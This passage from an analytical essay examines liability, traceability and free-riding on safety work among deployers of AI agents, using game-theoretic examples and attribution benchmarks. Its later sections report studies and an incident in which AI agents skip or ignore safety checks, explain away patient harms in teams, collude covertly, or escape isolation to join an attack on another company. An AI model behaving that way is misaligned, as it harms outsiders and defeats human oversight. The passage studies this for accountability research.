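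The ten deployers can face a similar choice under a fault rule. Return to the original figures, where each compliant agent lowers the risk by half a point. Suppose that a deployer that complied owes nothing, and that the deployers that lapsed split the whole loss equally if investigators can identify them, which happens with probability p. If k others lapse, a deployer that joins them expects to pay

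p × ($0.5 million + $1 million / (k + 1)).

The $0.5 million is the expected loss that its own lapse adds. The other term is its share of the $1 million of expected loss that remains even when everyone complies. Compliance costs $200,000 whatever the others do. With p at 0.25, the comparison is as follows.

| Other deployers that lapse (k) | Expected damages from lapsing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
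| 0 | $375,000 | Comply |
| 1 | $250,000 | Comply |
| 2 | $208,333 | Comply |
| 3 | $187,500 | Lapse |
| 9 | $150,000 | Lapse |

One or two lapses don't give the other deployers a reason to lapse. If three lapse, each of the remaining seven would save money by joining them, and once a fourth lapses, nobody has a reason to return to compliance. "All comply" and "all lapse" are both stable for any p between about 0.13 and 0.33. Above that range, complying costs less than lapsing even when everyone else has lapsed, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.35 would lead all ten deployers to comply. When each deployer owed a fixed tenth of the loss, even perfect tracing did not make them all comply.

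This result depends on charging the lapsed deployers for incidents that might have happened anyway. If a court made them pay only for the extra risk they created, each would expect to pay $125,000 at p = 0.25, no matter how many had lapsed, and all ten would lapse. But it may be impossible to tell which incidents careful deployers would have prevented.

An airline loses its own plane, so both airlines are better off if both screen. The deployers, however, pay less if everyone lapses, because outsiders bear most of the damage. At p = 0.25, each deployer expects to pay $150,000 if everyone lapses and $200,000 if everyone complies. In a more general paper, also called *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther characterize the smallest coalition that can tip everyone else into investing. Among the ten deployers, that coalition would need seven members, since the other three would then find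 it cheaper to comply. But the seven have no financial reason to start, so something other than damages would have to persuade them.

### Will customers pay for safety?

Trout distinguishes harms to a company's customers from harms to third parties, and argues that markets do much more to prevent the first kind. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts would win business, so competition encourages developers to try. Preventing a rare disaster that mostly hurts outsiders brings no such advantage. Competition also protects customers only if they can judge what they are buying. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems mostly did work that a person can check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Long tasks that pass through several companies' agents are much harder for a buyer to judge.

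A shared constraint creates another problem, even if customers are perfectly informed. Suppose the whole $100 million loss falls evenly on the ten deployers' customers. One deployer's compliance prevents $500,000 of expected loss, but its own customers receive only a tenth of that benefit, so they would pay at most $50,000 extra for it. The other $450,000 benefits its competitors' customers. Leaving liability aside, a deployer's customers would cover the cost of compliance only if they stood to bear at least 40 per cent of the loss.

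### A few large companies

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that larger groups fall further short of providing the collective goods their members need. A member with a large enough stake may provide the good even if no one else contributes, while members with smaller stakes free-ride.

In the ten-deployer example, suppose each company's liability is proportional to the number of agents it runs. With perfect tracing, a company that ran four of the ten agents would owe 40 per cent of the loss and would just break even on compliance. If the probability of tracing a harm, p, is 0.25, even a company that ran all ten would save only $125,000 per agent by complying. That is less than compliance costs, so it would lapse. Concentrating the agents in fewer companies solves the problem of small shares, but it doesn't make harms easier to trace.

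Olson's argument may apply better to developers than to deployers, because thousands of companies can deploy agents built on the same few models. But a developer's larger stake matters only if investigators can trace a failure to its model.

### A reputation the whole industry shares

An accident can damage companies that had nothing to do with it. Trout's main example is the American nuclear industry after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when operators realized that they were "hostages of each other". They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, issues report cards and relies mostly on peer pressure. Trout considers this self-regulation unusually effective.

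Unlike damages, reputational losses give companies an incentive to comply even if nobody can trace the accident. These losses also do not have to add up to the victims' losses, so Holmstrom's theorem does not limit them. Suppose each of the ten deployers loses an amount R in future business after any incident. One deployer's compliance saves it 0.005 × R, which covers the $200,000 cost only if R is at least $40 million. If all ten comply, each saves 0.05 × R, so universal compliance is worthwhile for them once R exceeds $4 million. Between those figures, every deployer wants the others to comply but would rather not comply itself. An industry body that polices its members is most useful in this range. Trout treats a shared reputation as a public good that careless firms can exploit.

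The nuclear industry also had a limited number of licensed operators and a federal regulator that could revoke their licences, conditions that many deployers lack. According to Trout, the institute once got a plant owner's top executives dismissed by passing damaging information to that regulator. A small deployer that can close and reopen under another name has much less to fear. Trout thinks the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could be a beginning but has a very long way to go.

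Shared reputation can also encourage concealment. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Deployers who share a reputation might similarly prefer that nobody investigate an incident too closely, which would lower the attribution probability.

### Repeated dealings and lasting commons

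Companies that expect to deal with one another again can punish a lapse by withdrawing their own cooperation. Under strict liability with perfect tracing, each of the ten deployers pays $300,000 a year if all comply and $600,000 if all lapse. A deployer that lapses alone gains $150,000 that year. If the others respond by lapsing permanently, it loses $300,000 in every later year. Ignoring interest, the threat is enough to deter a lapse if there is at least a one-in-three chance each year that the group will continue for another. If p is 0.25, the threat deters no one, because all ten deployers are better off when everyone lapses.

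The threat also requires the others to notice the lapse and to recognise the culprit when they next meet it. Neither is likely when agents meet only once, under names that anyone can create. Tomašev and colleagues propose tying identities to legal owners, which would make a culprit easier to recognise, but somebody would still have to detect the lapse.

Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, irrigation systems and pastures that their users managed themselves, in some cases for centuries. She identified eight features of the arrangements that lasted:

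- clear boundaries around the resource and its users;
- rules that suit local conditions;
- a say for most users in changing the rules;
- monitors who are users or answer to them;
- penalties that start small and rise with repeated or serious violations;
- cheap ways of settling disputes;
- governments that respect the users' right to organise;
- for larger systems, several layers of organisation.

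An open network of agents lacks clear boundaries, one of Ostrom's conditions, because strangers can join at any time. Monitoring is also difficult because a deployer usually cannot see another company's instructions or permissions, whereas a farmer can see a neighbour taking too much water. Small penalties do little to deter a party that can return under a new name. Agreeing on rules and settling disputes seem more achievable, since companies already develop technical standards together. A closed market that admitted only registered companies and required shared logs could meet most of Ostrom's conditions.

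Even then, the comparison with Ostrom's cases is imperfect. Herders who overgraze a pasture lose their own grazing, so rules that serve the users also protect the resource. When AI agents mainly harm outsiders, their deployers could run a stable association with rules that suit all its members but don't protect the public.

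## How often can a harm be traced to one agent, and through it to a company?

Most of the calculations for the ten deployers used an invented figure, a one-in-four chance that investigators can trace an incident to a given deployer. The evidence for a better figure is indirect. To make a company pay, someone has to find the agent responsible and then connect it to its owner. Researchers have measured performance on the first task in some detail, but mostly in systems that one team built and ran.

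### Finding the agent in a transcript

Researchers call the first task "failure attribution". An investigator, usually another language model, receives the transcript of a group of agents that failed at a job. It must identify the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an error as decisive if the job succeeds once the action at that step is corrected and the run continues from there.

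Most of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang and others published in 2025. It contains 184 transcripts of failed runs, in which experts labelled the agent and step responsible for the failure. In 126 of them, a program assembled the team of agents, and these transcripts average about nine steps. The other 58 run from 5 to 130 steps and come mostly from Magentic-One, whose designers set the agents' roles by hand. In the original study, a model that read the whole transcript at once named the right agent only 51 to 54 per cent of the time and the right step about 13 per cent, according to figures quoted in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

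Scores rose in 2026. Liao and colleagues' method starts where the failure becomes visible and works backwards through the information that fed into it. It marks where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where somebody corrected it, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges which one would have saved the run if repaired. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked several of the year's strongest models to attribute the failures. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, built a graph of the dependencies between steps and measured only whether their method found the right step. Unlike Liao and colleagues, they gave the method the correct answer to the original task.

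| Percentage correct on Who&When | Agent, long transcripts | Step, long transcripts | Agent, short transcripts | Step, short transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12 | 4 | 29 | 19 |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 74 | 33 | 67 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 82 | 36 | 67 | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (same study) | 79 | 39 | 62 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (same study) | 68 | 36 | 65 | 52 |
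| Wang and colleagues' method, best model for each set | – | 24 | – | 53 |

The 82 per cent is an imprecise estimate. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a test on only 28 long and 63 short transcripts, half of each set. If so, Opus 5 got 23 of the 28 long ones right, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 64 to 92 per cent. But the same study suggests that models could improve. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of one small model, Qwen 7B, found the decisive step in 48 per cent of the short transcripts, compared with at most 14 per cent for the model's own answers.

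The task is harder in longer transcripts. Wang and colleagues report that the best methods of 2025 found the step about 15 per cent of the time in transcripts of ten steps and almost never in transcripts of about a hundred. Liao and colleagues' method identified the step relatively well at every length, but it identified the wrong agent more often in some of the longer transcripts. Early errors are also harder to locate. In Magentic-One transcripts, Chen and colleagues' tool located 52 per cent of the errors made late in a run but 8 per cent of those made early, perhaps because a mistake in dividing up the work may have no visible effect until much later.

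For damages, identifying the agent usually matters more than identifying the step, because a deployer owes the same whichever of its agent's messages caused the harm. Identifying the step can still help show whether the model or the deployer's instructions were at fault. Suppose investigators name the right deployer 74 per cent of the time and that deployer then owes the whole $100 million. Keeping the constraint would save each of the ten deployers $370,000 a year, more than the $200,000 it costs. If the deployer owed only a tenth of the $100 million, the saving would be $37,000.

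### Why real cases are harder

Chen and colleagues built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in three systems to test how much the quality of the records matters. With full records, which include everything each agent read before it acted, their best method for working from records alone identified the right agent 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. With only the agents' outputs, the scores fell to 54 and 17 per cent. An investigator examining several companies' agents from outside would often have only the outputs. A company can see the messages its partners sent, but not the prompts and stored memories behind them.

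In these benchmarks, nobody had to ask a rival for its logs, and no owner stood to lose money if its agent was found responsible. Srinivasan writes in a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that exchanges between agents are typically unlogged and hard to reconstruct. A deployer may not know which other agents its agent called on.

Each transcript also has exactly one labelled culprit, and researchers use different rules to choose it. Suppose that one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it. Liao and colleagues choose the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run, so they would blame the first agent. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the error. When no single correction would have been enough, Wang and colleagues choose the error whose correction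 would have helped most. In one of their cases, a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming language, the coordinating agent passed them on, and a third agent made up an answer. Under their method, the third agent was the culprit. If the three agents had belonged to different companies, the choice of rule would have determined which company had to pay for the harm.

Even experts applying the same rule disagree. Before the people who labelled TraceElephant discussed their answers, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

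Some harms don't come from a decisive error. For example, the two driving models that blocked an ambulance were each following a sensible rule. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also warn that agents can coordinate in ways that look exactly like innocent behaviour, even to an observer who can read every message.

Real investigations may well do better than these tools, though. Wang and colleagues' method takes about five minutes per transcript, while a lawsuit can last for years and lets the parties demand documents and question witnesses. It is also easier to identify the right company than the right agent if one company owns several of the agents involved.

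For harms that cross company lines, a rough estimate of the attribution probability starts from the 54 per cent that Chen and colleagues reached with outputs alone. If usable records exist for three quarters of incidents, and the agent that investigators name has an identifiable owner three quarters of the time, the probability is about 0.30. If both fractions are a half, it is about 0.14. The fractions are guesses, so 0.25 is only a plausible value.

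Mistaken attributions also cost careful companies money. Suppose again that investigators are right 74 per cent of the time, that their errors fall evenly on the other nine deployers, and that the deployer they name owes the whole loss. If nine deployers lapse and the tenth complies, the tenth expects to pay $130,000 a year for incidents that the others' lapses caused. It can't reduce that bill by taking more care, only by leaving the network. Wang and colleagues present their method as an aid to diagnosis and warn against using it to assign accountability automatically.

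### How much did each party contribute?

When several agents contributed to a harm, naming one culprit may be the wrong goal. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure responsibility by degrees. Their starting point is an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody caused it. So they count how many other votes would have to change before one voter's choice became decisive. If that number is N, the voter's degree of responsibility is

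1 / (N + 1).

Here five other voters would have to switch sides before a sixth could change the winner, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, everyone who voted for the winner has a degree of 1. A party that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

The same calculation works for a shared rate limit. Suppose ten agents use a service that fails if six or more of them exceed their limit. If all ten exceed it, four others would have to stay within their limits before any one agent could prevent the failure by doing the same, so each agent's degree of responsibility is 1/5. If exactly six exceed it, each of those six has a degree of 1.

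These degrees add up to 2 in the first case and to 6 in the second, so they can't serve as shares of a loss. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the related point that the degree "does not act like probability at all", although both lie between 0 and 1. A court that charged each deployer its degree multiplied by a $100 million loss would collect $200 million when all ten agents broke the limit and $600 million when six did. Collecting more than the loss is one way around Holmstrom's theorem, but it would be hard to justify as compensation. The degrees do add up to 1 when a single lapse ruins the protection. If three companies in a chain kept no records, two of them would have to change before the third one's choice mattered, so each has a degree of 1/3.

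The result also depends on how much detail the description of events includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. If the description includes only who threw, both are causes of the broken bottle. If it also includes whose rock hit, Suzy is the only cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. So if two agents send a third the same harmful instruction, whether the slower one counts as a cause may depend on whether anyone kept a reliable record of when each instruction arrived.

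Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what a party knew, or should have known, before it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A deployer deciding whether to keep a constraint is in the same position as a marksman, because it can't know in advance whether its agent will be the one that matters.

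Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that the degree of responsibility qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility. That may make it useful to a court that wants a defensible ranking of the parties. But the calculation assumes that all the relevant facts about the events are known, and investigators usually don't have them all.

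### Procedures that leave only one party responsible

Another approach is to arrange agents' decisions so that no two agents share responsibility for an outcome. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter definition of responsibility than Chockler and Halpern do. An agent is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Diffusion occurs when two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. For example, if the US President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed the bill and Congress could have overridden the veto.

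Naumov and Tao prove that when agents take turns and each sees the earlier moves, avoiding diffusion of responsibility requires concentrating power in one agent. With two agents, one must be a "dictator", able to secure any of the possible outcomes alone. With more agents, the procedure must be an "elected dictatorship", in which earlier moves may determine who decides, but on every path some agent can at some point choose among all the outcomes.

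If one company's agent proposes a payment and another company's agent approves it, either could have stopped the payment. Under this definition, both are therefore responsible if it goes through, and the only way to avoid this diffusion of responsibility is to remove one agent's veto. That seems unwise for a dangerous action, because two independent checks catch more errors than one.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, illustrate diffusion with a river whose fish die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible if the fish die. The theorem does not cover simultaneous decisions. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter can guarantee the result, so nobody is responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility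 gap.

Many shared safety constraints work the opposite way, and one lapse is enough to cause the harm. If ten deployers choose independently, none can guarantee safety by complying. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, even the only deployer to lapse is therefore not responsible, although Chockler and Halpern would give it a degree of responsibility of 1. A known order of action helps somewhat. A last deployer that sees the other nine have complied can guarantee safety, so it is responsible if it lapses. But if an earlier deployer lapses, later ones cannot prevent the harm and nobody is responsible, so the gap remains. Jiang and Naumov illustrate this with a clemency board and a state governor who must both agree to spare a prisoner. If the board refuses first, neither is responsible for the execution. They also prove that no efficient general method exists for checking whether a procedure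 is free of gaps or of diffusion, even when each party acts only once and in a fixed order.

The law could instead assign responsibility to one party after a harm occurs. Srinivasan suggests, among other things, presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. As in an elected dictatorship, one party would answer for the result, but the developer may never have had a dictator's control, since its agent may have chosen the other agents while running.

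### What one company's records made possible

The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how much investigators can learn from extensive records. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR could also form a view of what the agents had been trying to achieve.

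A single company ran all the agents, so investigators could tell who was answerable without working out which of the 700 was decisive. That spared them the hardest part of the problem. Even so, OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it. If ten companies had each run some of the agents and held some of the messages, the same reconstruction would have needed all ten to cooperate, and the companies with the most to hide would have had the strongest reason to refuse.

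### Tying agents to their owners

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from several other companies. Three months later, federal investigators report that the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the one that approved the connection gave a build number that nobody recognises.

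Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that AI agents lack. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human or company that can answer for it, which is enough to make a deployer pay. "Thick" identity sorts the agents themselves into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law could penalise an agent directly.

Their proposed "algorithmic corporation" is meant to supply both. It would be a legal entity run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Every act in its name, such as signing a contract or spending money, would need a digital certificate unique to that entity. The agent in charge could delegate limited permissions to other agents. Anyone could then trace a certified action to the human owners.

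A certificate should work well for payments and contracts, because the other party can refuse to deal with an agent that lacks one. It is less useful for a rule such as not passing on unverified instructions, because an agent needs no legal authority to send a message. Certification would help there only if the network rejected messages from uncertified agents. And a certificate shows who authorised an action, which may not be enough to establish who caused the harm.

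In the rough estimate above, identifying every owner would raise the attribution probability from 0.30 to about 0.41. That would give a deployer just enough reason to comply if it would owe the whole loss, but far too little if it would owe a tenth of it.

Companies may not volunteer to make their agents traceable. Arbel and colleagues point out that making or using an agent carries a risk of liability, so its makers and users would, other things being equal, prefer it to be hard to trace. Creating a new copy of an agent is also far easier than stealing a person's identity. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short and propose legal mandates, which governments could enforce by controlling access to things that are hard to do without, such as American markets or computing power.

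### Recording every handoff

Tracing a harm through an agent to a company requires both a record of what the agent did and a way to identify whose agent it was. Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record each time one agent hands work to another, stating which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Srinivasan wants each agent's identity linked to its developer, whereas Arbel and colleagues want it linked to the owner. Both links would be useful if, for example, one developer's model runs six of ten agents and the failure might lie with either the model or its deployers.

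Much of the technology for tracing harms already exists. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology made agent identity a research priority in February 2026. Srinivasan argues that a legal duty to use such tools is still missing.

In a long chain, nearly all companies would have to comply with the duty. Suppose that one missing set of records makes an incident untraceable, that full records let investigators name the right agent 66 per cent of the time, as in Chen and colleagues' tests, and that every agent has a known owner. To reach an attribution probability of 0.4, each company would have to keep usable records about 88 per cent of the time in a chain of four, and about 95 per cent of the time in a chain of ten. These figures somewhat overstate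 the compliance needed, because the records on either side of a gap can still narrow the search.

Tamper-proof ledgers stop a company from rewriting its records after an incident, but not from leaving something out or entering something false at the time. Requiring both agents to sign a record of each handoff would help, since a company could then falsify the record only with its partner's agreement.

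Good records may matter more for the share of the loss a traced company owes than for its chance of being traced. If records show whose lapse caused an incident, a court has no reason to divide the loss by ten. For a deployer that investigators can trace half the time, owing the full loss raises the yearly saving from compliance from $25,000 to $250,000, which is enough to make compliance worthwhile.

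### Would a company keep evidence against itself?

Companies have a reason not to keep records, because the records can be used as evidence against them. In the earlier calculation, keeping records added $125,000 a year to a deployer's expected damages, on top of the cost of keeping them. Each company therefore has an incentive to free-ride on the others' record-keeping, and the companies whose agents are most likely to cause harm have the most to gain from keeping no records.

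That calculation leaves out a private benefit to careful deployers, whose records can clear them by showing that their agents received a planted instruction and did not pass it on. The benefit is larger under a fault rule, where proof of care ends the deployer's liability, and larger still if investigators often blame the wrong party.

A stronger reply is to make missing records count against the party that should have kept them, by having courts presume that party liable. Suppose the same deployer would owe $10 million if held liable, and the other nine keep no records. If it keeps records, it expects to spend $475,000 a year on damages and record-keeping. If it doesn't, it has a 6 per cent chance of an incident each year, so it would expect to pay $600,000 a year if the presumption always succeeded. Keeping records would be cheaper as long as the presumption succeeded in more than 79 per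 cent of incidents. Courts already shift the burden of proof in some cases where a victim can't tell which of several parties did the damage.

Such a presumption works only against a company that someone can link to the incident. If a deployer keeps no logs but its agent has a verified identity, other deployers' logs will identify it and make the gap in its own records obvious, whereas a deployer whose agent uses a throwaway name may never be identified. If the penalty for missing records is high and anonymous agents can still join the network, some deployers will make their agents anonymous. Identity requirements therefore have to take effect before the presumption does, or at the same time.

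A presumption strong enough to change behaviour will also apply to companies that lost their records by accident, and small deployers may find it harder than large ones to keep reliable backups. Deployers would also have reason to produce logs that look complete but are uninformative. Alternatively, the operator of the market or message network could record each handoff, so that no deployer decides whether the evidence exists. Deployers would then have to trust the operator with their commercial secrets, and the operator would have no record of dealings between agents outside its network.

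## Do AI agents themselves free-ride on safety work?

An AI agent pays no damages and keeps no profits, so it doesn't directly face the incentives that lead a company to neglect safety work. But agents still choose whether to check a suspicious document, test a shared program or warn another agent, and this work mostly helps someone else.

An agent might leave such work undone because it would lose more than it gained by doing it, as with the ten deployers. It might also treat the work as somebody else's job, the diffusion of responsibility that Darley and Latané found in bystanders. In their 1968 experiment, students in separate rooms heard over an intercom what sounded like another student having a seizure. Helping took the same effort for everyone, but 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who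 thought four others were listening.

### Contributing to a common fund

The simplest tests are public-goods games. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. When all seven share one pool, an agent gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so it does best by giving nothing. Yet if everyone gave everything, each would end up with 32 tokens instead of 20. Agents could also join a group whose members paid to reward or fine one another.

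OpenAI's early reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, often free-rode, defined here as giving 5 tokens or fewer. o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time and o1-preview 51 per cent. Four models without this training, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, never did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that better reasoning may reduce cooperation.

Their results for a third reasoning model, o3-mini, make this less clear. It free-rode 7 per cent of the time at its low reasoning setting, never at medium and 30 per cent of the time at high. All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the game did not put anyone's safety at stake.

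### Paying to find out what threatens someone else

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* tests newer models on a task closer to safety work. Each agent picks one of several options for its own case and can see how much each option is worth. One option is secretly unsafe, and only another agent can find out which. To do so, the other agent has to pay a fee and give up a reward of 0.35 it could have earned from its own work. It can then post a warning.

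One version of the experiment isolates the incentive. Scripted partners behave so that the team succeeds exactly when the tested agent pays. Success is worth 1 in total, of which the tested agent receives a share α. If the fee is k, the agent gains by paying only if

α ≥ 0.35 + k.

This is the deployers' condition, p × s ≥ c / (d × L), with different variable names. With a fee of 0.05, the threshold is 0.4, the same as for the ten deployers. The fee never exceeded 0.40, so paying always benefited the group.

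Each of five models made 3,015 decisions at various fees and shares. Close to the predicted threshold, three switched from mostly keeping the reward to mostly paying. The average error was 0.013 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.030 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 paid more than half the time at every setting, so they had no threshold to measure.

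The models differed most when paying would leave them worse off. The last column of the table comes from the full version of the game, with two agents, no scripts and a fee of 0.10.

| Percentage of decisions in which the model paid | All cases where paying cost it more than it gained | Share 0.05 below the threshold | Share 0.05 above the threshold | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
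| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 0 | 99.8 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 15 | 100 | 90 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70 | 67 | 99 | 51 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 27 |

The models that paid at a loss understood the payoffs. All five correctly answered at least 99.7 per cent of separate questions about them. Fable 5 typically acknowledged that it would earn slightly more by not paying, and in one case wrote that it would "not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Opus 4.8 behaved more strangely, usually keeping the reward when its share was just below the threshold but paying about two thirds of the time when it had no share.

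For the ten deployers, p × s is 0.025, far below their threshold. Agents that behaved like Sol or Nemotron would never pay in that position, while an agent like Fable 5 nearly always would. But the wording of the task may explain part of the difference. The prompt made the agent's own payoff its objective, so Sol may have been following instructions rather than showing a selfish disposition. The prompt also asked each agent for a one-line rationale that included a "safety-or-format check", which may have reminded some models of the danger to others.

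### How the same models behave without a script

Fable 5's generosity did not carry over to the full game, where it paid in 27 per cent of cases and its teams never succeeded. About half of its attempts broke the game's formatting rules, so refusals to pay do not fully explain these failures.

Sol changed in the opposite direction. In the full game, when the fee is between 0.15 and 0.30, two agents do better if both pay than if neither does, but each would do better still if only its partner paid. The ten deployers face the same incentives when tracing is perfect and each owes a tenth of the loss. At a fee of 0.20, Sol paid 78 per cent of the time and Opus 4.8 paid 53 per cent. Sol's rate was still 70 per cent at a fee of 0.30, where paying stops benefiting the pair, and then fell to 4 per cent at 0.40. So Sol, which followed its own payoff exactly in the scripted test, acted here more as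 if the pair's total mattered. An agent's willingness to free-ride seems to depend on the task description as well as on which model it runs.

Agents paid less often in larger groups, which looks like the bystander effect. Opus 4.8 paid 90 per cent of the time in groups of two but 14.7 per cent in groups of ten, while Sol's rate fell only from 100 to 96 per cent. But the team reward depends on every agent choosing correctly, so paying is riskier in a large group. With two agents and a fee of 0.10, paying is worthwhile if the partner pays at least 90 per cent of the time. With ten, each of the other nine would have to pay almost 99 per cent of the time. Opus 4.8 may therefore have doubted that the others would all pay, rather than expecting them to do its work. A deployer might be similarly cautious when one agent's lapse ruins the protection.

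The study also found that tuning for results can remove safety work. When an automatic procedure rewrote Muse Spark's instructions to raise its score, team success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, but agents went from paying for information in 51 per cent of cases to almost none. The new instructions exploited a pattern in the game, in which the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Without that pattern, the success rate was 12.5 per cent with the new instructions and 89 per cent with the original ones. A deployer that tunes its agents on past results could lose a safety check in the same way and not notice until conditions changed.

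### When a team does worse than one agent

In ordinary teamwork, agents pay no fee for running a test. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. Most of the work came from Anthropic, and the main results are for its Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten of the twelve tasks involved writing consulting proposals based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In one, the client wanted a regional bank to become more profitable, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending. Teams wrote more effective proposals than single agents but scored lower on ethics. Single agents scored higher on ethics partly because they refused more often, but they still led by 2.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 after the researchers excluded refusals.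 Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals also found the teams' work less ethical.

The transcripts suggest dividing the work was part of the problem. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, didn't consider the ethics of the whole proposal. When other agents raised concerns by email, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In a task to build a news recommender, one agent had written a balanced ranking algorithm but still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. Shen and colleagues suggest having a reviewer may even reduce scrutiny, because each agent assumes safety is somebody else's responsibility.

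The ethics gap varies by model. With the later Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consulting tasks and almost disappeared in a medical task, but it stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no similar gap. This is weak evidence that they work safely in teams, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5 mini struggled to send emails in the right format.

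### Nine agents and a sepsis classifier

To look for the cause, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a follow-up study, *Aligning AI Teams*. They asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager split it into eight parts, one for each of eight coders. The manager and coders all ran on the same Claude model.

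No program could meet both of the task's goals, which were to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the budget allowed treatment for only 14. Any program that stayed within budget would have missed at least half the cases.

Teams of Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, missed 16 to 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the same model did alone, a gap of about 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for the older Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The gap did not consistently grow as models improved, however, since Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the news recommender.

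Srinivasan and colleagues then had another model read the transcripts of every run and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was harming patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents, even though a team had nine agents that could have done so. Some agents saw the failures and ignored them, explained them away, or said that someone else should fix them.

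Across all five models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on average. Controlling for testing, discovery and attempted fixes reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the original gap. Most of the reduction came from adding attempted fixes to the controls.

The researchers acknowledge that the 84 per cent is not a causal estimate. They randomly assigned runs to teams or single agents but did not control which runs included a test or a fix. The model that read the transcripts also had each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgments, although it had to support each one with a quotation. Still, the pattern fits diffusion of responsibility well. The researchers add that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that freely changes other agents' work can also do damage.

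### What a designated safety lead changed

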